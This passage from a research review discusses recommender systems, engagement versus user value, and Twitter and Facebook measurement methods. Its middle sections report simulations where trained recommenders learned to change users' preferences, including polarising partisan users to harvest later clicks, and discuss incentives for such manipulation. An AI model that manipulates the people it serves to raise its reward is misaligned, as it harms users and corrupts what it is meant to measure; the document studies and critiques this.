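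Users can limit their own losses by leaving. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, no user's expected value falls below zero, because the user would stay away. But zero means the platform is only as good as the alternative, which is poor if all the user's friends are on the platform. Being able to leave also doesn't help people who are harmed by what others see. Several platforms told the workshop that users given a mostly chronological feed came back less often over months or years. This counts in favour of ranked feeds if the thoughtful part of the user decides whether to come back. It counts for less if habit brings people back, or if the feed has changed what they want, a possibility the next section discusses.

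Departures may also be a very weak signal. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who repeatedly choose between two recommended items and doing something else. Most prefer popular items, and a few love niche ones. If those few are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. In one case, a policy that starts with one item of each kind and then adapts to the user's choices lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%. By the model's formulas, a user shown only popular items already picks one about 84% of the time, so engagement can't rise much further, while utility has no upper limit.

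The 53% figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that rarer tastes are stronger. If 1% of users like niche items, for example, each niche item is worth 99 to them and each popular item is worth 1. It matters more that the loss falls on people with unusual tastes and would barely change total engagement. This is the kind of harm a fairness researcher would look for.

Creators also adapt to how content is ranked. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) proves that when they do, and all users are alike, ranking by engagement can serve users worse than random recommendations. With two types of user, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random.

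Competition between recommenders might help if leaving one platform is difficult. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a network of users who either cooperate with their contacts or exploit them. Users copy the behaviour of contacts who do better, and a recommender suggests replacements for contacts who exploit. Engagement is the number of replacements, so a recommender that maximizes it benefits when there are always exploiters to replace. When an engagement recommender served everyone, about 6% of users ended up cooperating, compared with 52% under an "aligned" recommender that suggested only cooperators. When the aligned recommender started with a tenth of the users and the engagement recommender with the rest, more than half of them switched to the aligned one, and cooperation reached 47%.

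These runs are weak evidence that competition helps. Carvalho had trained recommenders to maximize engagement on smaller networks, but the competition runs replaced them with a simple one that suggested contacts at random. The aligned recommender was given the identities of the cooperators, so the runs left out the problem of measurement. Users could also switch recommenders and keep all their contacts, which people leaving Facebook cannot do. Carvalho adds that a recommender trained under competition might learn to serve users well until it dominated the network and then exploit them.

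## Simulations of recommenders that change what users want

Some preferences are easier for a recommender to satisfy than others, because the platform has more content for them or because people with strong tastes click more than people with mild ones. A long-horizon recommender can therefore gain by moving users towards these preferences, even if it loses some clicks at first, as the example of Ann and Bob showed.

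Russell argued in 2019 that feeds would learn to change what users want. Researchers then tested the idea on simulated users. In a simulation, they can observe users' preferences directly at every step, which is impossible on a real platform. However, they also write the rule for how the simulated users change, and that rule may not match how real people change.

### Incentives that myopic training can miss

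Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that it is harder than it sounds to keep recommenders myopic, which is the obvious remedy if the trouble comes from optimizing over many steps. They considered a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve if it makes better predictions, or if it changes who uses the service and what those people like. They call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

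Their simplest test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Reward this round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should always defect, even though constant cooperation would earn it more. Ordinary training algorithms produced learners that defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still counted only the present reward. A learner that has just cooperated starts the next round in a better position, so selection tends to keep it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm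 that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes learned to cooperate even without selection. When set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs.

The same kind of selection happens when a company keeps the best of several rankers, so even rankers that score only the next click could be selected for changing users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Each type of user became more interested in whatever topic the recommender showed them, and came back more often if they already liked that topic. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Selection added to these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, so a test on a less accurate recommender could have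 missed the problem.

The researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from changing users would go to another learner. This largely worked in the game but failed in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, a paper first circulated in 2021, studied recommenders that do plan ahead. They drew a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what that includes the system's decisions and rewards. Two of its paths matter most:

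$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t \qquad\qquad A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

Here A is a recommendation, S is the record of the user's responses so far, R is the reward, and θ stands for the user's opinions, which the recommender can't see. Designers intend the first path, in which a good recommendation gets a click. In the second, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, and the change brings clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if some change of opinion would increase the reward. A trained recommender exploits it if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. Researchers can simulate that world, but a platform can't create it for real users.

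Designers can't simply delete the second path, because the recommender needs a record of past clicks to learn anything, and those clicks depend on the user's opinions.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user, and the strongly left-wing kind starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for a centrist or right-wing post. Each post from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a probability of 0.75. This is a simplified rule based on a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

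If the recommender showed this user only left-wing posts, it would get 12 clicks on average. If it showed eight right-wing posts first, and those were enough to raise the probability to the ceiling, it would average 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing posts afterwards, or 17.3 in all.

A Q-learning recommender learned this strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on, and devoted the second half to left-wing posts. For right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom opposing posts did not affect, got mostly centrist posts. The recommender used the same strategy on types of partisan user that were not included in its training.

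Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a crude rule that picks posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best record. The rule earned similar rewards. They found this worrying, because repeated training kept converging on tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. But the similar rewards also mean that tampering helped the recommender little, as Freitas-Groff had suspected, and that a company could have forbidden it and lost little reward. The crude rule isn't entirely harmless, since about three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side.

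### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022) asked whether a company could predict changes in what users want before releasing a recommender, and then train it to avoid causing them (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*).

The simulation represents a user's preferences and each item of content as points on a circle. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for an item on the opposite side. Users choose from a list and are more likely to pick items they value more. Their preferences then change under a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. Users drift towards preferences that would let them enjoy the feed they expect, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current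 one.

All simulated users started with preferences near 130°. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random near 80°, and even less random near 270°. Predictable users yield more engagement, so a recommender could gain by shifting preferences towards either angle. With random recommendations, users' preferences drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove them to 270°, and the myopic one pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

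A real company wouldn't know the rule by which its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current preferences from past feeds and choices, then predicts the next choice. It was trained only to predict choices, without access to the true preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the recommender produce a feed and the network pick an item from it, added both to the history, and repeated the process.

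The network's estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that knew the true rule, but Carroll and colleagues had to assume they knew how preferences turn into choices. The estimates were still good when that assumption was moderately wrong, but got worse with larger errors.

They also needed a way to recognize harmful changes. They didn't try to define these, and instead chose some "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be very bad, and treated any large departure from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is whatever change the user would have undergone with random recommendations, which they call the natural preference shift. They measure the distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift as

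$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses under recommender π, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user prefers by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user would have preferred under the safe shift.

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 0° to 90°. If the user picks an item at 90°, it is worth 1 under the new preferences and 0 under the old ones, so that step adds 1 to the distance. An item at 45° is worth 0.71 under both and adds nothing. The formula therefore measures how differently the old and new preferences value the chosen items, and it can be zero even when preferences have changed a lot.

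The penalty subtracts both distances from engagement. The recommender therefore maximizes a weighted sum of its items' value under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight.

| Recommender | Value to current self | Value to initial self | Value to random-feed self | Sum |
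|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, with items that users would have been indifferent to at the start. Its sum is 35% worse than the myopic recommender's, which is 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon recommender's. The penalized recommender's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues had trained it to maximize this sum. The separate columns are more informative. The penalty made the items far more acceptable to the user's other selves, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the ordinary myopic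 recommender, the loss was only about 8%.

Those results came from training on the simulated users themselves. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the penalized recommender on a neural network's imitation of those users, it still scored 15.52. But the network's estimate for the unpenalized recommender was too high, at 7.17 compared with a true score of 3.36. A company that relied on such forecasts would have picked the penalized recommender but badly underestimated the harm from the unpenalized one.

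Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive. They acknowledge that real people also change their preferences because they learn things about the world, and add that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice.

### Which changes are acceptable

A random feed is a doubtful standard for natural change because it still influences people. In this simulation, it moved users about 50° from where they began. Many people also use recommenders because they want their tastes to change. Someone who asks a music service for help getting into jazz would be annoyed if it avoided changing their taste because random songs would never have done so.

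Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that only a user's meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or, like one of the two authors, dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care how a change comes about, and may welcome one that results from their own learning but resent the same change if somebody engineered it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item might affect them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content, and ask for consent. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say if the inference is wrong.

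A recommender can give such warnings only if it can forecast its own effects, and Carroll and colleagues had to make strong assumptions to do that. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences themselves.

Another approach avoids judging preferences and tries to remove the incentive to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates it with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the robot's reward as if the person stayed where they were, so pushing them doesn't increase the reward and the robot takes the long way round. If the person falls in anyway, the robot takes the short path. The equivalent for a recommender is to score each recommendation as if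 the user's preferences had followed some default course. The recommender then has no incentive to change those preferences or to keep them fixed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger's news simulation and found that it slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the changes the system causes by accident are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions, but say this could fail if the content that most interests a person also happens to radicalize them.

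Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how far preferences can move with no planning at all. In their model, preferences p and items q are again arrows of length 1, and each recommendation pulls the user towards items they like and away from items they dislike:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

With η = 0.1, a user whose liking for an item starts at 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, likes it at 0.74 after 25 showings and at 0.996 after 50. A recommender can therefore get high ratings by picking almost anything the user doesn't dislike and repeating it. Because high ratings are this easy to get, Dean and Morgenstern look instead for a mix of items whose effects cancel out, and prove that one exists if the available content is varied enough. The model leaves out boredom, which would work against repetition.

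Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, doubt in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that any formula can settle which changes are acceptable. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. They prove for a simple class of such cases that if the changed person yields a higher average reward, a system with a long enough horizon will always make the change.

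A shorter horizon isn't a reliable cure, because it can hide the costs of influence. Clickbait gets a click today and erodes trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead registers the loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues go on to compare eight objectives, and find a fault in each:

| Whose judgement the system maximizes | Main problem |
|---|---|
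| The user's at each moment | Rewards the system for making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have been without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on that, and can still cause unwanted change |
| The user's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
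| The user's at the next step only | Still allows clickbait |
| That of one version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version the user could become, compared with doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The fourth row covers the natural preference shifts of the 2022 paper, so Carroll was criticizing his own earlier proposal. The last row is the most cautious, and in Bob's case it allows the system to do nothing. It isn't clear what that would mean for a recommender, since a feed has to show something. The mathematics doesn't distinguish a teacher from a propagandist, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same equations can also describe influence that seems desirable if one tells a different story about them.

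In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger identify four things that a definition of manipulation might require: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. A system has intent in this sense if it can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had the incentive and arguably the intent. Their simulation can't show covertness or harm, because its users have no awareness and no interests beyond clicking. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the same framework to the Act's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques. It treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it, since people can be manipulated openly.

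### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders were traditionally myopic, but that long-horizon training was a growing trend led by YouTube, Meta and others. Companies have since reported several large deployments of it. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a system trained to maximize value over a whole session replaced one that optimized only a single step ahead. Users watched 8.85% more videos, and "long watches" of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%.

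Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, went further and trained its recommender to maximize the lifetime value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the company used this method for over 20 million users of its Kwai live-streaming feed in 2024, and revenue rose by 38.64%. On its short-video feed, weekly retention rose by 0.021%, which the company considers highly significant at its scale. By that standard, the 30% loss of engagement from Carroll's penalty would be unacceptable.

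*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applied the method to the early stage that narrows millions of items to a shortlist, and estimated from logged data that it would outperform training on single responses. Myopic ranking is also still in use. The formula that X published in August 2026 adds up predicted responses to one post at a time. These examples show that long-horizon recommenders are in use at large scale, but we can't infer from them what share of feeds such recommenders control, because companies tend to publish their successes.

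Most of these systems also plan only one session ahead, which is probably too short to change someone's politics and then profit from the change. Kuaishou's system is the closest to what Russell described. Its published results cover revenue, watch time and retention, which don't show whether viewers' tastes changed.

Companies can also pursue long-term value without a planning algorithm. Pinterest trained its recommender to predict whether users would return to the images they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95–1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a live video recommender that was trained partly on questionnaire answers and increased both watch time and reported satisfaction. But the feed may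 also have changed satisfied users' standards, and a questionnaire given only afterwards can't detect that.

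## Measuring what users value on Twitter

A real platform records clicks, replies and other behaviour, plus a few survey answers, but unlike a simulation, it has no record of what each user wants. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed a way to estimate from behaviour whether a user valued a post, and tried it on Twitter's notifications. Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt were at Berkeley, and Luca Belli was at Twitter. They presented the work at the fairness conference FAccT and thanked the safety researcher Tom Everitt for comments on a draft.

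### Measurement theory

The method comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) introduced it to fairness researchers in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call the thing being measured a construct and a particular way of measuring it an operationalization, and argue that many unfair outcomes come from a mismatch between the two. For example, to find the patients who most needed extra care, American health providers used software that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for needs. Safety researchers would call this a wrong objective. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they had poorer access to care, and only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black.

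Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measure's reliability, which is whether it gives the same result when nothing has changed. For example, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach also recommend checking validity, which is whether the measure captures the right thing. They treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. For instance, a valid measure should agree with other good measures of the same construct and should not pick up something unrelated. People may also disagree about what a construct such as fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach consider this a dispute about values and want people to argue it openly rather than leave it hidden in the mathematics. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that act as judges.

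### The hidden variable and the anchor

Milli and colleagues represent value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. Behaviours such as clicks and replies are evidence about V, and the platform should rank items by P(V=1 | behaviours) instead of by a weighted sum with hand-picked weights. The difficulty is that the data never show V itself, so V could stand for any hidden cause of clicking. To tie it to value, the designers choose one behaviour, the anchor A, whose relation to value they are willing to assume. Twitter users could tap "See less often" on a notification, and Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value:

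$$P(V=1 \mid A=1) = 0$$

Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. They open 400 (behaviour B) and tap "See less often" on 50, including 10 that they opened. In probabilities, P(V=1) = 0.5, P(B=1) = 0.4, P(A=1) = 0.05 and P(A=1, B=1) = 0.01. Suppose also that A and B are independent given V: among notifications that users don't value, those they tap "See less often" on are no more or less likely to be opened than the rest. The calculation then takes three steps:

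1. Users value none of the 50 notifications they tapped "See less often" on, and they opened 10 of these, or 20%. By independence, they open 20% of all the notifications they don't value, so P(B=1 | V=0) = 0.2.
2. That makes 100 of the 500 unvalued notifications. The other 300 opened notifications must be among the 500 valued ones, so P(B=1 | V=1) = 0.6.
3. Users therefore value 300 of the 400 notifications they open, so P(V=1 | B=1) = 0.75.

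The same reasoning gives a general formula:

$$P(V=1 \mid B=1) = 1 - P(V=0)\,\frac{P(B=1 \mid A=1)}{P(B=1)}$$

A behaviour is strong evidence of value if it is much rarer among notifications with a "See less often" tap than among notifications in general. The result also depends on assuming that users value half of all notifications. If they valued 80%, the estimate for opened notifications would be 0.9 instead of 0.75. Milli and colleagues also assumed 50%, and argued that the choice matters little because it only rescales the scores. That is reasonable if the platform only needs to rank items, but 0.75 is not a trustworthy estimate of the share of opened notifications that users value.

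Real behaviours depend on one another, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it. Milli and colleagues therefore drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. They make three assumptions about the anchor, writing **B** for all the other behaviours together:

1. The anchor is sensitive to value. Whatever else a user did, the probability of a tap differs between items they value and items they don't: P(A=1 | **B**=b, V=1) ≠ P(A=1 | **B**=b, V=0) for every b.
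2. The anchor has no children, meaning that no arrow leads out of A. This is reasonable if the tap is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
3. Once a user has tapped, the behaviours that led to the tap reveal nothing more about value: P(V=1 | A=1, Pa(A)) = P(V=1 | A=1), where Pa(A) stands for the variables with arrows into A, other than V.

Milli and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the data determine P(V=1 | behaviours) uniquely if the designers also supply P(V=1), P(V=1 | A=1), and the frequency of the behaviours in Pa(A) for valued and unvalued items. Nobody can observe that last quantity, so they estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough heuristic, and acknowledge that an algorithm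 trained to get clicks may increase clicks for reasons other than value. In their final network, clicking and opening both have arrows into the anchor, so the figures for those two behaviours come from this comparison and not from the anchor.

### The test on notifications

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on recommended notifications, such as "Users A, B, C just liked User Z's tweet", sent to millions of people. Users could open a notification from their phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab, which had the "See less often" option.

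They compared three networks. The simplest, called naive Bayes, treats all behaviours as independent given V, as in the example above. The second adds the steps that Twitter required, such as opening or clicking before replying. The full model also adds arrows from opening and clicking to "See less often". The table gives P(V=1) after each behaviour, before the researchers replaced impossible values with 0:

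| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Required steps only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Staying over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Like | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Watching a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Open | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Click | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |

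A probability can't be negative, so the negative numbers show that the independence assumptions were wrong. By the formula above, −1.194 for a click means that the click rate was about 4.4 times as high for notifications on which users tapped "See less often" as for notifications in general. Under naive Bayes, a click therefore counts as a sign of dislike.

The second network produced few negative values, but most behaviours still lowered the probability of value below its starting point of 0.5. Twitter didn't require users to look at a notification before tapping "See less often", but Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to tap it after looking, probably because they wanted to know what the notification was first. When the network included arrows for this effect, every behaviour except opting out raised the probability, and likes and retweets raised it more than clicks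 did. The figure for opting out remained slightly negative, so the assumptions still don't hold exactly.

The full model can also distinguish combinations of behaviours, which a weighted sum of separate behaviours cannot do. If a user spent a long time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen, the probability of value was 0.906. If the user had instead clicked on it in the notifications tab, the probability was only 0.641. This makes sense, because someone in the notifications tab was already using Twitter.

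The figures for replies and quotes are harder to accept. People often quote a tweet to mock it, yet the model infers that they valued every tweet they quoted. Replies score almost as high as likes, although the paper gives an angry reply as an example of engagement without value. The method can discount angry replies only if the people who write them also tap "See less often", and someone enjoying a fight has little reason to do that. If Twitter had ranked by this measure, it might well have repeated Facebook's mistake of counting angry comments as meaningful contact.

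### What counts as success

To validate their measure of what users value, Milli and colleagues used the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that lists five kinds of evidence for validity. They didn't report an increase in engagement, as papers on recommenders usually do, because they wanted a measure that differs from engagement, and a rise in engagement can't show that such a measure is right.

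Evidence based on content concerns whether the recorded behaviours are enough to capture value. If a platform recorded only clicks, no model could make up for the missing data. Evidence about cognitive processes concerns whether people act for the reasons the designers assume. Milli and colleagues rejected the like button as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. However, they report no study of why people tap "See less often".

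Evidence based on internal structure concerns whether the variables relate to each other as expected, for example whether a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a click. This is the only one of the five kinds of evidence that Milli and colleagues checked, which they did by comparing the three networks. The result is weaker than it looks because they added the last two arrows when the second network's results seemed wrong, then judged the full model by the same expectations. New data, or expectations written down in advance, would have made a harder test.

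They suggest gathering evidence from relations with other variables by checking whether the measure predicts survey answers and whether it differs by the race or sex of a tweet's author. The second check is a standard fairness audit. Milli, Carroll and colleagues later surveyed Twitter users about their feeds, but they did so to evaluate the engagement ranking, not this measure. Evidence from consequences would require Twitter to rank by the measure and see whether more users complained or left. The paper reports no such trial, so it doesn't show whether ranking by the measure would have made anybody better off.

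It also doesn't test reliability in Jacobs and Wallach's sense, since three days of data can't show whether the figures would hold a month later. Milli and colleagues present regular refitting as an advantage because the meaning of behaviours changes. For instance, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of interest when Twitter began to play videos automatically. But if the figures change after refitting, the cause could be either new habits or a faulty model, and the method can't distinguish between them.

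### Who taps "See less often"

The method assumes that the notifications users tap "See less often" on are typical of all the notifications they don't value. In the example with 1,000 notifications, users opened 20% of the 50 they tapped "See less often" on, but they might have opened half of the other 450 they didn't value, out of curiosity or irritation. They would then have opened 235 notifications they didn't value, leaving only 165 they valued among the 400 they opened. The true probability that a user values a notification they opened would be 0.41, but the observed data would be the same and the method would still give 0.75.

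People who use such buttons may well differ from typical users. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. A Facebook analysis found that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts strategically, to help themselves or a cause. In the notifications test, people who only opened notifications from the home screen had no chance to tap. A tap may also mean that the user liked the tweet but didn't want a notification about it.

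Negative feedback can still improve a feed. When Facebook used taps on the X in the corner of posts to predict dislike and added the prediction to its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. This result supports using dismissals as one signal among several much more strongly than it supports using them to define what users value.

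Behavioural data also lack some information, whichever anchor is used. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people who keep scrolling after they have had enough do not dismiss the content that keeps them there. Twitter has no record of what they would otherwise have done with that time, or of how a post affected the person it was about. If a feed changes someone's tastes, that person may stop dismissing posts they used to dislike, and the measure would show an improvement. Milli and colleagues concluded that platforms need to give users richer ways to respond.

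### Return visits as evidence of value

Returning to a platform may reflect people's considered wishes better than clicking does. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate impulsive visits from those people make because the platform is useful to them. The title refers to the psychological theory that people have a fast, impulsive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2.

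They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The user's rate of visiting at time t is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ \alpha^{1}_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha^{2}_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right]$$

where μ is a base rate and t′ runs over past visits. The size of α¹ depends on how well a session matched the user's impulsive tastes, and α² on how useful the session was. The main assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive effect fades faster. With the values in most of their tests, 4 and 1, about 2% of the impulsive effect is left after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the other.

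Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times are enough to separate the two effects if the effects fade at different rates, the sessions vary enough, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. A recommender that learns from each visit would normally violate the last condition.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data from the same model. It recovered the simulated user's preferences well, and ranking by the estimated utility gave the user the greatest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by impulsive and considered tastes together gave roughly half as much when the two were even slightly opposed. But one test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single user, who would need about 280 years to produce them at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but a platform would need to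 know which users are similar. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, so the method would probably count a lasting habit as usefulness.

### Choosing the weights

Platforms mostly still use weighted sums of predicted user actions. The code X released in 2026 predicts 15 actions, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and it treats "not interested" as one term in the sum rather than as an anchor for the rest. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) examines how a company should set such weights.

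They call a behaviour value-faithful if users do it more with items they value than with items they don't. Some behaviours are also harder to predict than others, often because there is less data on them. If VF_j is the value-faithfulness of behaviour j and σ_j² is the variance of the prediction error, the best weight for users is

$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

A better sign of value can deserve less weight if the platform predicts it badly. For example, if likes are twice as value-faithful as clicks but predictions of likes have four times the variance, a like should get half the weight of a click.

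Their model also includes two producers who can manipulate behaviours, for instance with a clickbait headline. Their equal efforts cancel out, so the best weights for users don't change. The producers still waste that effort and would be better off if the platform favoured behaviours that are hard to manipulate. This assumes that manipulation doesn't affect the quality of what users see, whereas in *Clickbait vs. Quality* it does.

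Milli, Pierson and Garg tried the formula on data about some 70 million links that people had shared on Facebook. This time they used a positive anchor, the "love" reaction, which they counted as one unit of value. They valued every other reaction according to its correlation with "love". They set the weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. They compared the result with a ranking by Facebook's own weights, which valued each emoji reaction, including the angry one, at five likes. Their weights produced more user value, but they had chosen the definition of value themselves. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better news sites, which is stronger evidence because neither outcome was part of that definition. Nobody saw the new rankings, so the test couldn't measure how users or publishers would have responded.

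### Surveys in live ranking

A survey can replace the anchor with a direct question, which the platform can put to a random sample instead of relying on the few users who find a button. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items. One said its models' predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with users' real answers. Such predictions can still help. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

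Because answers depend on wording, companies can choose the question that suits them. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could use an innocuous question this way to justify a controversial change. Surveys may be less common outside the largest platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls their use in recommendation "far from pervasive", because they are laborious, noisy and annoying to users. One exception it cites is Pinterest, which uses surveys about inspiration and relevance to check new models before launch.

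In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey predictions improve retention, though several platforms had told them that they do. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The new model was right 63.2% of the time when it identified a video as a match, compared with 48.3% for Facebook's older rules. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reports that retention improved too. This is good evidence that engagement alone missed something users could easily have told the company, but it is little indication of what Meta would do if users rated a feed higher but used it less.

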